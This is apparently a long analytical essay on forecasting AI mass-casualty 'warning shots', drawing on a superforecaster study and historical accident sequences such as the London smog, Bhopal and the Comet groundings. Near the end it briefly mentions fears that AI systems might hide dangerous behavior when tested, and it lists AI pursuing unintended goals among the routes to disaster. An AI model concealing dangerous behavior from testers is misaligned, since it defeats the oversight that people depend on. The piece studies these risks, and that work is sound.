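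A database that starts to include fake videos or near misses will grow faster than one limited to injuries, and researchers can compare its totals from before and after the change only if they reclassify the old cases. All of these databases also miss harms that no one reports. Cebrian and colleagues simulated how regulators' choices affect reporting. When the simulated regulator prioritized the most serious risks, it dealt with more of the problems that experts had found but could neglect those that ordinary users had noticed. Users who get no response have less reason to report the next problem, which makes the record less complete.

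The same researchers extended the OECD trend to 2030. Their middle scenario has about 1,000 cases a month, their worst has more than 2,500, and their best has fewer than in 2024. The scenarios forecast how many cases the monitor will record, and they give little indication of how large the largest case will be.

Tracking the deadliest AI-caused event each year would give a more useful warning of large disasters. Among attacks connected with chatbots, the highest toll rose from two deaths in 2025 to eight in 2026. But there are so few cases that the increase comes from a single attack, at Tumbler Ridge, and there is little reason to think AI caused it.

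### Routes to a mass-casualty event

Individual incidents are so far below the threshold that the first AI disaster to kill 10,000 people would probably involve a different kind of harm from those recorded to date, one that can kill many people through a single cause. Grey and Segerie discuss biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and failures that spread through connected systems. On deliberate misuse, they argue that AI removes bottlenecks, so one determined person might be able to do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money.

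Researchers can test part of that argument without working with weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about practical skill than a model's score on a written exam, because a person can have good instructions and still fail in the lab.

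The trial gives reason to doubt that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about the danger now, because the models of December 2026 are much more capable and someone with scientific training might use them better than a novice would. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit. Repeating it with current models would help show whether the bottleneck remains.

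In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, a panel of leading superforecasters would see at least a 90% chance that a technology able to cause human extinction would exist by 2100. For the median skeptic, this was the second most informative question in the study, after whether superforecasters as a group would become more worried about AI.

Public forecasts are little help in judging how likely a first disaster is. The proposed Metaculus question with five death thresholds had no forecasts. A prediction market on Manifold, *will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, concerns near-extinction by 2100. Its traders put the chance at 66% if there is an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and at 4% if there is a catastrophe and the response is good enough. The market gives no probability for the catastrophe itself, and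 trading was so light that one person could have set either number.

In the spring of 2023, the study's skeptics put the risk at one in 400 over a little under eight years. About four of those years remain as of December 2026, if the deadline is the end of 2030. If the skeptics had thought the risk was the same every year, the lack of a first disaster by now would lower their estimate to about one in 750. But anyone who expects AI to become more capable should have put most of the risk in the later years, especially since the question requires two disasters, so for them the lack of one so far is only slightly reassuring.

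## Why escalating warning shots would reassure some worried forecasters

The concerned group answered the question about escalating warning shots twice and gave opposite answers. At the start of the project, its median chance of existential catastrophe was 25%. In the ten-minute flash forecasts, the median rose to 37% if the pair of disasters occurred. In the in-depth forecasts, which took about an hour, it fell to 17%. Both versions of the question used the same thresholds.

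| Median forecast | Concerned, flash | Concerned, in-depth | Skeptics, flash | Skeptics, in-depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the pair by 2030 | 9% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the pair occurs | 37% | 17% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 23.3% | 23.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

In the flash version, the worried group's forecast if the pair of disasters occurred was 37%, making the pair one of the events that would worry them most. Only a declared war between major powers ranked higher, at 40%, while a single AI disaster came to 32%. In the in-depth version, the forecast for the pair was 17%, making it what Rosenberg and colleagues call a green flag, an event that would make people less worried. The skeptics' median was about four times as high in the in-depth version as in the flash one.

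### How far to trust the reversal

In the flash forecasts, six concerned participants said the pair would raise their estimate of the risk and two said it would lower theirs. In the in-depth forecasts, three said it would raise their estimate and four said it would lower theirs, so one different answer could have reversed the majority. These counts come from an appendix table, and some of its rows contradict the main text, so anyone relying on them should check them against the study's replication data.

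Only seven members of the group gave in-depth answers, and they were not the same set of people who had given flash answers. The median is therefore the fourth-highest answer. One participant put the chance of catastrophe after the pair at 90% and another put it at 6%. With answers that far apart, the median can change a lot when one or two people join or drop out, even if nobody changes their mind.

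Rosenberg and colleagues compare the 17% with the group's mean starting forecast of 28.4%, a fall of about eleven points. The starting median of 25% is a fairer comparison and gives a fall of eight points, but even that may be too high a starting point for the people who answered in depth. Their median forecasts were 17% if the pair occurred and 23.4% if it didn't. Someone who held both views and gave the pair a 5% chance would have an overall forecast of about 23%, so the fall for a typical respondent may have been closer to six points.

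The organizers' notes on the in-depth version probably don't explain the fall. The organizers ruled out stock market losses and violence that could have happened without AI, which should have made a qualifying pair more alarming. Timing may have mattered more, because the flash forecasts came first and political interest in AI was growing quickly that spring. Someone who had just watched officials react to GPT-4, which had caused no disaster, could reasonably expect a much stronger reaction to 100,000 deaths.

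Rosenberg and colleagues cite the reversal as a reason to doubt how robust any of their conditional forecasts are, and the exact medians deserve little weight. But in both versions, some worried people expected the pair to reassure them and others expected it to worry them more. That disagreement needs explaining whichever median is closer to the group's real view.

### What a disaster reveals and what people do about it

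A disaster can change a forecast in two ways. The evidential effect is the change in estimated risk from what the disaster reveals about AI and how well people can control it. For example, if AI kills 100,000 people, it is probably more powerful or harder to control than most people had thought. The response effect is the change in actual risk from what people do afterward, such as passing laws, shutting systems down or spending more on safety.

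The same conflict came up over whether METR would find dangerous abilities in leading AI models. Riley, a concerned participant, thought such a finding would make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer. "I don't know how it all washes out," Riley wrote. Five members of the group would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points after such a finding, and two would have lowered theirs.

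The forecast of one of those two, Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned, with little reference to policy, that an AI system that showed testers these abilities without causing a disaster would most likely already share its makers' aims. So the evidence itself can be reassuring. This argument is much harder to make about escalating warning shots, because by then AI has already done enormous harm.

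An invented example shows how the two effects could produce both of the group's medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to control or easier to control. The forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 45% in the first case and 5% in the second, or 25% overall. The pair of disasters is four times as likely if AI is hard to control.

| | AI hard to control | AI easier to control | Overall |
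|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any disaster | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of the pair | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Probability after the pair | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of catastrophe, ignoring any response | 45% | 5% | 25% before the pair, 37% after |

The pair has a 5% chance overall, and four of those five points come from the case in which AI is hard to control. Once the pair has happened, that case therefore has a probability of 80%. The new estimate of the risk is

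0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5% = 37%

So far, this counts only the disasters' effect as evidence. Suppose they also frighten governments and developers into measures that cut the remaining risk by 54%. The estimate then falls to 17%, although the forecaster's view of how inherently dangerous AI is has not changed since the previous step. A forecaster who considered only the evidence would give the flash median, and one who also counted this response would give the in-depth median.

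A response that cut the risk by about 32% would bring the forecaster's estimate back to 25%. But a careful forecaster would already have allowed for the chance of a disaster and a response, which makes the starting estimate slightly lower. The response would therefore have to cut the risk by about 34% before the disaster and response together counted as good news.

The example's numbers were chosen to match the medians. The example shows that one set of beliefs about AI can lead to either answer, but not that anyone in the study held those beliefs. The reassuring answer requires a large cut in the risk from AI that is hard to control, which accounts for 36 of the 37 points of risk after the pair. Making easily controlled AI perfectly safe would remove only one point. If measures worked only on AI that is hard to control, they would have to cut the risk there from 45% to 20% to bring the total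 down to 17%.

The concerned group's other forecasts give some idea of what it would take to cut the chance of catastrophe by 54%. One in-depth question was whether the US government would adopt at least five of 12 policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser published through Open Philanthropy in April 2023. The group's median chance of catastrophe was 18% if it did and 27.8% if it did not, a reduction of about 35%. On a flash question about an enforced international pause in AI research lasting at least six months, the medians were 9% with the pause and 21.75% without it, a reduction of about 59%.

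These comparisons are rough, because forecasters would also learn something about the world from the fact that it adopted such policies. Still, the comparisons suggest that a package of American rules would barely reach the break-even point in the example. To lower the risk from 37% to 17%, the response would have to be about as effective as the group expected an international pause to be.

### Society as an immune system

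James, one of the skeptics, compared society to an immune system, which suggests that early harm would prompt people to find and contain dangerous AI before it could do worse. He thought AI experts underrated very good but imperfect safeguards, and he expected people to strengthen them if METR found the dangerous abilities it was looking for.

The policy response to a first disaster is less reassuring if a second one follows, because the second is evidence that the response was weak. Suppose that after the first disaster, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the response is strong. The forecaster also thinks a second, larger disaster has a 10% chance of happening if the response is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. If the second disaster happens, the probability that the response was strong falls to about 33%.

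The time between two AI disasters affects how much the second counts against the response to the first. If they came only 46 days apart, like WannaCry and NotPetya, the second would be little evidence of whether new laws work, because no legislature would have had time to pass and enforce them. A second disaster two and a half years after the first, with new rules already in force, would be much stronger evidence that people could not contain the danger.

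Someone who finds the pair reassuring could accept all this and still expect the second disaster to prompt an adequate response, even though the first did not. Perhaps 10,000 deaths would lead to hearings and voluntary promises, while 100,000 would lead governments to shut down the most dangerous systems. This view is coherent, but it assumes people would respond far better the second time, and their response to the first disaster gives some reason to doubt that.

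Expectations about how society would respond may also explain why the same event would move the two camps in opposite directions. The skeptics already assume a good response in their low estimates, and two disasters, the second larger than the first, would undermine that assumption. Many in the concerned group have less faith in society, so their estimates include many futures in which nobody acts until it is too late. For them, a disaster large enough to force governments to act might make some of those futures less likely.

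The participant who answered 90% may have had a different kind of event in mind. An existential catastrophe that began before 2030 would itself pass the higher threshold. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone soon after it could kill 100,000 people might have pictured the start of that catastrophe, which would leave no time for a response.

### Whether the answer would narrow the disagreement

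The reversal also changed whether the question would bring the two camps closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, which gave 121 pairs, and calculated how much each pair could expect to disagree after learning the answer. For the median pair, expected disagreement would shrink by 1.01% with the flash version of the question and grow by 0.89% with the in-depth version.

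These averages depend mostly on the forecasts for the case where the pair of disasters does not occur, because both groups think that case is much more likely. Suppose a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and a skeptic at 0.1%, and each gives their group's median answers for the chance of the pair and the risk if it occurs. Their forecasts if the pair does not occur can then be calculated, because each starting forecast must equal the average of the forecasts with and without the pair, weighted by the chance of each outcome.

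| Gap between the two forecasters, in percentage points | Flash answers | In-depth answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| If the pair occurs | 36.7 | 15.7 |
| If the pair does not occur | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| Expected gap once they know | 23.9 | 25.2 |

With the flash answers, the concerned forecaster would be more worried after a pair of disasters, so they must be slightly less worried, and closer to the skeptic, if no pair occurs. The in-depth answers have the opposite effect. The forecaster would be less worried after a pair, and without one must become slightly more worried and move away from the skeptic, because a disaster that might have frightened people into acting has not happened.

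The calculation averages the two outcomes using a compromise between the forecasters' own probabilities for the pair. This is about 1.4% for the flash answers and 1.1% for the in-depth ones, so the last two rows of the table are nearly the same. The study's percentages differ from those in the example because its scores use a logarithmic measure of disagreement instead of percentage points and because each comes from a real pairing.

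If the disasters actually happened, the gap between the camps would change in the opposite direction from the average expected change. On the flash answers, the gap would widen, because the concerned forecaster would rise by 12 points and the skeptic by only a fraction of one. On the in-depth answers, it would narrow, because the concerned forecaster would fall and the skeptic would rise. Calling a question "divergent" because it is expected to widen the disagreement could easily mislead, because the label describes only what the camps should expect on average.

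Both average effects are tiny, but the effects vary a lot between pairings, which the median doesn't show. The flash version would narrow the disagreement more than any other question for six of the 121 pairings, and the in-depth version would for five.

### A question that includes the response

Forecasters answering the original question have to imagine what people do after the disasters. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a question that specifies part of this in *Conditional Trees*, a companion project at the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked each for reasonably likely events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

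The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and gave them to eight superforecasters. It then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question, CX50, has the short title "AI causes large-scale deaths, ineffectual response" and a deadline of 2050. On average, the forecasters expected its answer to be worth 6.34% as much as learning whether AI would cause extinction. The second-highest question scored 3.55%, and the best question from the websites scored 0.28%.

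The in-depth question about escalating warning shots scored only 0.01% on this measure of the value of information among the skeptics in the earlier study. The two scores are not directly comparable. The 0.01% is a median, while the 6.34% is a mean, which a single high score can raise. If seven of the eight forecasters had scored the question at 1.5% and the eighth at 40%, the mean would still be about 6.3%. The later deadline also allows 20 more years for the deaths to occur, so forecasters may consider them more likely and expect to learn more from the answer.

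The words "ineffectual response" may still account for some of the high score, because they rule out the main reason for finding a disaster reassuring. In the invented example, a forecaster who knew that the response had achieved nothing would stay at 37%, or perhaps go higher, because a society that fails to respond effectively to mass deaths may fail again. But the eight people who scored the question were relatively skeptical superforecasters, so the result doesn't show whether worried experts would agree with one another about it.

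The runner-up question describes a warning shot that need not kill anyone. According to a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, it would count if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Experts who considered this question thought extinction more than twice as likely if such an event happened as if it did not.

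A reader of the summary found this surprising, since a warning shot might also spur governments and AI companies to act and so reduce the risk. Avital Morris, who worked on both studies, replied that only four to six experts had made forecasts on each of the relevant questions. Morris added that the concerned group, which overlapped substantially with these experts, had expected escalating warning shots to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. This supports the response effect as an explanation for the 17%, though Morris did not mention the flash forecasts, in which the same group's median had gone up.

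Morris suggested that experts might expect a weaker reaction to AI taking over administrative decisions than to AI killing people, or might think the takeover harder to reverse. The small number of forecasters could also explain the difference, as could the wording of the question. If AI has frozen people's assets for more than a year, nobody has managed to unfreeze them in that time, so the definition already includes part of the failed response, much as it does in the top-scoring question. Forecasters have more reason to hope that people will respond well after two sudden disasters with many deaths.

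Forecasters could separate the two effects by answering the question about escalating warning shots in two parts. They would estimate the risk if the pair of disasters occurred and governments changed nothing, then the risk if the pair led to a specified response, such as an enforced international pause. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts that combined conditions in this way. If the concerned participants agreed on both estimates, their dispute over the pair would be about how likely governments are to act, whereas a disagreement on the first estimate would be about how dangerous AI itself is.

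## Past accidents that grew, and accidents that were stopped

Participants in the 2023 study often argued from history about how people would respond to dangerous AI. Riley, in the concerned group, wrote that the world had come very close to nuclear war several times, that more countries had acquired the bomb despite efforts to stop them, and that governments had responded badly to climate change. Riley thought regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

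Self-driving cars were a more hopeful comparison. One of the project's moderators told Zoe, another concerned participant, that regulators had slowed those cars down. The moderator expected governments to restrict AI too if there were warning shots. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among the skeptics' arguments, and later events partly support it. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. But Tesla's driver-assistance systems have stayed on the road despite dozens of deaths. Cruise had a few hundred cars and needed a state permit to run them, whereas huge numbers of people own Teslas and are legally responsible for driving them.

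Y2K was the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Blake, a skeptic, grouped it with the Halley's Comet scare as a prediction of disaster that sounded well reasoned but did not come true. However, companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault, so the warning may have prevented the disaster. The evidence is mixed, because some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures. James, another skeptic, described a "warning paradox" in which the more people worry about a danger, the more likely they are to prevent it. James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high.

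None of these analogies involves one disaster followed by a larger one. Y2K had no first disaster, and the nuclear crises Riley had in mind ended without a war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. Industrial, transport and medical accidents are a better test, because some of them happened again on a larger scale.

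### Deadly smog, 1930 to 1952

In early December 1930, still air trapped smoke from factories and coal fires in the Meuse Valley, a steelmaking district near Liège, Belgium. The Environment & Society Portal reports several thousand cases of lung trouble. W. P. D. Logan's *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952* gives 64 deaths, and other counts range from about 60 to 67.

The authorities called an inquiry on December 6, and experts performed autopsies and collected air samples. By December 13, people were already disputing the official view that fog alone was to blame, according to The Brussels Times' *Today in History*. In November 1931 the inquiry reported that abnormal weather had probably caused the disaster, according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*. But the valley had had similar fogs in 1897, 1902 and 1911, and weather cannot poison anyone unless the air contains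 something poisonous. Members of the inquiry suspected sulfur from burning coal. A Danish scientist, Kaj Roholm, later argued that fluorine from the factories was the cause. Environmental History treats that explanation as settled, but other researchers have disputed it.

One of the Belgian investigators, the pathologist Jean Firket, calculated in a 1936 paper that a proportionate disaster in London would cause about 3,200 sudden deaths. Nobody in London seems to have acted on his estimate. Belgium did not pass a national law on air pollution until 1964.

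The next famous case was much smaller. In late October 1948, smog from a zinc works and a steel mill settled on Donora, Pennsylvania, and killed 20 people. The epidemiologist Devra Davis, a former resident, told the science journalist Janet Raloff that 50 more died within a month. The company that owned the zinc works blamed the weather and called the smog an act of God. The US Public Health Service investigated, but it had no power to limit factory emissions. *Chemical Mixtures*, a review of how regulators assess pollutants, describes a 1955 federal law as a response to smog like Donora's. That law mainly paid for research, and Congress did not authorize national air-quality standards until 1970.

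About four weeks after Donora, a five-day fog killed some 300 people in central London. That was 15 times Donora's immediate toll, but it drew far less attention, perhaps because the deaths were scattered through a huge city and showed up mainly in statistics.

A much denser fog settled on London early on December 5, 1952, and stayed for four days. Logan estimated its effect from death registrations in Greater London, which rose from 2,062 in the week ending December 6 to 4,703 the next week, then fell to 3,138 the week after. Those last two weeks had 3,717 more deaths than if registrations had stayed at the first week's level, and 4,075 more than the average for the same weeks in the previous five years. Logan settled on about 4,000 extra deaths, and noted that daily deaths had begun to rise on the first day of the fog. Most of the dead were over 45, and many, though not all, already had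 weak lungs or hearts. The National Archives' *The Great Smog of 1952* quotes the record of a 61-year-old woman with no history of chest trouble who fell ill on December 6 and died four days later.

The true death toll may be three times as high. Deaths stayed above normal into the new year, and the government suggested that influenza was the cause. Bell and Davis (2001), in *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*, rejected that explanation and attributed about 12,000 deaths through February 1953 to the smog.

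Firket's estimate of 3,200 deaths, which he reached by scaling a small disaster up to a large population, was close to Logan's figure. London's smog killed 200 times as many people as Donora's because about 600 times as many people were breathing it. The danger to each person was no greater in London. About 14,000 people lived in and around Donora, so 20 deaths there came to roughly 1.4 per thousand. Greater London had about 8.5 million people, so 4,000 deaths came to roughly 0.5 per thousand.

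The British government was slow to respond, and National Geographic reports that health authorities played down the harm. In a report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* collection, a local medical officer wrote that people cause pollution even if the weather is an act of God, and complained that people demand action only until another disaster takes over the headlines. This time the pressure lasted, and a government committee recommended controls on smoke. In July 1956 Parliament passed a Clean Air Act that let local councils ban smoke from homes as well as factories. A similar fog in December 1962 still killed several hundred Londoners, far fewer than in 1952.

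### Small accidents before Paris and Bhopal

On June 12, 1972, a rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The crew managed to land, and all 67 people aboard survived.

Investigators quickly found that the door had failed because ground staff could force its handle shut even when the latches had not fully closed. In July, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended a change that would make this impossible, along with vents to protect the floor if a door failed anyway. The board had no power to order these changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did, but its head instead agreed informally with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would fix the door through service bulletins, which airlines had no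 legal duty to follow.

Dan Applegate was an engineer at Convair, the contractor that built the DC-10's fuselage. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, he wrote a memo predicting that more doors would come open over the next 20 years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not press the matter with McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for the changes.

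On March 3, 1974, the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people aboard died. Workers had not fitted a part meant to prevent the door failure, although the factory had recorded it as fitted. The plane near Windsor had carried only 56 passengers, and the light load probably helped its floor hold up better. The FAA then made the changes to the door compulsory, and in 1975 it ordered airlines to protect the floors of wide-body jets.

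The Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, also had smaller accidents before its major disaster. In December 1981, phosgene, a poisonous gas used at the plant, killed a worker. Another phosgene leak sent about two dozen workers to the hospital in January 1982. That May, safety experts from the American parent company inspected the plant and warned that it could release toxic material. A leak in October made nearby residents ill. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, wrote articles warning of a catastrophe, but the state's labor minister told legislators that the plant was no danger to the city.

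The company acted on some of the inspectors' findings, but then the plant lost money, cut costs, and became less safe. By late 1984, managers had turned off the refrigeration for the tanks of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that boils at about 39°C. The flare that should have burned off escaping gas was shut down for repairs. On the night of December 2, water entered one of the tanks and set off a reaction that released about 40 tons of gas over the city. Union Carbide blames a saboteur, while most other investigators blame poor maintenance and design. The state government eventually attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and some estimates exceed 15,000.

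The earlier leaks had mostly involved a different chemical and had different immediate causes, so fixing each cause would not necessarily have prevented the disaster. But they all happened at a plant that handled poisons badly beside a crowded city, and an inspector with the power to close it could have done so for that reason alone.

### Accidents that people stopped or slowed

In the fall of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. Nobody had tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require anyone to. More than 100 people died, including 34 children.

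Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, noticed the deaths in October and alerted the American Medical Association, whose chemists identified the poison. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then tracked down bottles through sales records, pharmacies and patients. They could legally seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and selling it would have been legal if the label had said "solution".

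The inspectors recovered all but about six of the roughly 240 gallons the company had made. Without the recall, if patients had taken the rest and died at the same rate, there would have been about 4,200 deaths, more than Logan's estimate for London. This is a rough figure, since doctors would probably have stopped prescribing the medicine once they heard the news.

Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933. It passed one in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The United States has not had another diethylene glycol poisoning on that scale. Other countries have, decades after the danger became known, because not every country had a regulator able to check what medicines contained. Contaminated medicines killed more than 80 children in Haiti in 1995 and 1996, and contaminated cough syrups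 killed about 70 in the Gambia in 2022.

The Comet, the world's first jet airliner, had to be grounded twice. On January 10, 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline, BOAC, voluntarily grounded its fleet. Investigators did not yet have enough wreckage to establish the cause, so engineers made dozens of changes to guard against fire and other possible causes. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

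This time the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate. Engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the fuselage split open. The metal had cracked from fatigue, which none of the changes from the winter had addressed. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in 1958, and fatigue did not cause another series of crashes like those of 1954.

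Stopping steamboat explosions in the United States took much longer. Congress considered its first bill in 1824, and by 1837 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to study why boilers burst and had proposed a law. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing roughly 150 people. That July Congress passed a law requiring owners to have their boilers inspected, but it did not specify what a safe boiler was or what inspectors had to test. Explosions continued, including one on the *Louisiana* that killed roughly 150 people at New Orleans in 1849. After several more disasters, Congress tried again in 1852.

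The new law limited boiler pressure and required tests at one and a half times the operating pressure. It also required licenses for engineers and pilots on passenger boats and created a federal inspection service that could revoke them. Deaths from explosions fell afterward, but the worst explosion came in April 1865, near the end of the Civil War. The *Sultana* had left Vicksburg, Mississippi, with a hastily patched boiler and more than five times its legal load, mostly freed Union prisoners. The explosion and fire killed more than 1,100 people.

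### Repetition without growth

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months because of the same design flaw. The first, a Lion Air flight, crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The plane's flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and a false reading from that sensor made the software repeatedly push the nose down. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and Boeing began changing the software. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

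On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure and killed 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States followed two days later. American regulators did not let it fly again until November 2020.

The death toll fell from 189 in the first MAX crash to 157 in the second, but the danger had not declined. The planes were nearly the same size, and the second carried fewer people. Because a plane's capacity limits the toll, a second crash of the same model can hardly ever kill ten times as many people as the first, unless the first killed very few of those aboard. Someone who waited for the toll to grow before acting would have missed the most important evidence from the MAX, that the same fault had caused another crash after the official remedy.

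### Comparing the sequences

The table applies the study's tenfold, three-year pattern to actual death tolls of any size.

| Sequence | Earlier deaths | Later deaths | Interval | Ratio | Meets the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meuse Valley 1930, Donora 1948 | 64 | 20 | About 18 years | 0.3 | No |
| Donora 1948, London 1948 | 20 | About 300 | About 4 weeks | 15 | Yes, on Donora's immediate toll |
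| Donora 1948, London 1952 | 20 | About 4,000 | About 4 years | 200 | No |
| London 1948, London 1952 | About 300 | About 4,000 | About 4 years | 13 | No |
| DC-10 door, 1972 and 1974 | 0 | 346 | 21 months | Undefined | Only if a near miss counts |
| Bhopal, 1981 and 1984 | 1 | 3,787 | Just under 3 years | 3,787 | Yes |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 | No comparable US repeat | None | None | No |
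| Comet, January and April 1954 | 35 | 21 | 88 days | 0.6 | No |
| *Moselle* 1838, *Louisiana* 1849 | About 150 | About 150 | 11.5 years | About 1 | No |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 189 | 157 | 132 days | 0.8 | No |

Only Bhopal clearly meets the pattern, by a few weeks. Whether Donora and London in 1948 meet it depends on the death toll used for Donora. If Davis is right that 70 people died there, the ratio falls to about four. The ratio between London's 1948 and 1952 fogs is also uncertain, because the 300 deaths in 1948 were in the central county and the 4,000 in 1952 were in the whole metropolitan area. Deaths in the central county rose by about 1,500 in the worst week of 1952, so comparing the same area would give a ratio of at least five but possibly less than ten.

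All of these disasters killed fewer than 10,000 people, the study's lower threshold, unless the higher estimates for London or Bhopal are right. No technological accident that killed 10,000 people seems to have led to a related one that killed 100,000, within three years or longer. The closest candidate for the larger disaster is the failure of the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in China's Henan province during a typhoon in August 1975. The official toll is about 26,000, and estimates that include later hunger and disease exceed 200,000. But no dam failure in the previous three years had killed close to 10,000 people. Asbestos and leaded gasoline have killed far more than 100,000 people, but the deaths were gradual and can't be divided into a first and second disaster.

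A pair of AI disasters that met the study's death thresholds would therefore have no close precedent among technological accidents, although WannaCry and NotPetya came close to meeting the damage thresholds. The skeptics thus have some historical reason to think a deadly pair unlikely, but past accidents are weaker evidence about a technology that could reach far more people at once than a chemical plant or an airliner.

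### What separated the two groups

Four things seem to have affected whether people stopped a sequence of accidents: whether they knew the cause, whether anyone had the power to halt use, how much a halt would cost, and how visible the harm was. The cases are few and famous, so they can suggest which factors matter but not how much each one does.

Knowing the cause of an accident mattered less than one might expect. Investigators understood the problem with the DC-10's door within weeks, but 346 people still died in a later crash. Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate before anyone understood the plane's fault, and grounding the planes protected passengers. BOAC had earlier put passengers in danger by resuming flights after fixing faults that might not have caused the accident. A regulator that does not know the cause of an accident can still prevent another by keeping the product out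 of use until it does.

The power to halt use mattered a lot, but only when officials were willing to exercise it. Belgium's investigators explained the deaths in the Meuse Valley but had no power to limit the smoke. In 1972 the FAA had the authority to order changes to the DC-10 but chose a voluntary arrangement. The FDA had a much weaker law in 1937, but it used a labeling error to seize almost every bottle it could find. The steamboat law of 1838 required inspections without setting standards for them, which may have reassured passengers without making them much safer.

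Officials probably acted faster when a dangerous technology was easy to give up. Patients could take sulfanilamide as tablets, and airlines could replace the few Comets in service with propeller planes. Londoners could not simply stop heating their homes in winter, and Americans along the Mississippi depended on steamboats. In both cases, governments made the technology safer over years instead of banning it. Bhopal fits this explanation badly, because the plant was losing money and making little pesticide by 1984, so closing it would have cost much less than closing a busy one. Cost-cutting made the plant more dangerous, but nobody shut it.

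Visibility explains some of the contrast between aircraft and smog. Everyone can see that a plane has crashed and roughly how many people died. Smog deaths look like ordinary deaths from bronchitis or heart disease, so the toll becomes clear only in statistics. *London Fog* (Hanlon, 2018) compared weekly deaths with the dates of fogs and found that fogs caused at least one in every 200 deaths in London between 1866 and 1965. Few of those fogs became famous disasters. Winston Churchill, the prime minister during the 1952 smog, never commented publicly on it, according to National Geographic. After the two Comets crashed in 1954, killing 56 people, he reportedly ordered that neither money nor manpower should limit the search for the cause.

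### Where AI differs

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers could stop it much faster than FDA inspectors could find bottles of medicine. It could also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas McDonnell Douglas needed workers to modify each aircraft. These advantages disappear when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone can then copy them, and the developer has no list of customers it could use to recall every copy.

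Investigators may learn less from an AI accident about how to prevent the next one than they can from an aircraft accident. The DC-10s in the 1972 and 1974 accidents had essentially the same door. An AI model may have a more capable successor within months, so a measure that would have prevented the first disaster might not work on the system that causes the second. Investigators could find the crack in the Comet's metal, but they cannot yet trace most of an AI model's decisions to a specific fault. The Comet's history suggests that it would be risky to resume using an AI system after fixing only the most likely cause of an accident.

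Boilers and cargo doors also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, which is why boiler tests worked. Criminals who use AI, however, may change their methods after each new safeguard, and some participants in the 2023 study feared that AI systems themselves might hide dangerous behavior.

Some AI systems would be harder to stop than others. Withdrawing one product might be about as easy as withdrawing the Comet airliner. Halting systems that hospitals, banks and power companies use every day would be more like banning coal fires in a London winter. Developers would also have a reason to resist. Riley argued that a company will accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it sees a much larger chance of great wealth, because it keeps the gains while everyone shares the risk.

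Firket calculated how many people would die if the same thing happened somewhere larger. His approach suggests that a small AI accident is better judged by how many people or organizations depend on the system that failed, and whether it could fail for all of them at once, than by whether the death toll rises. A fault that kills three patients in one hospital is much more concerning if thousands of hospitals run the same software.

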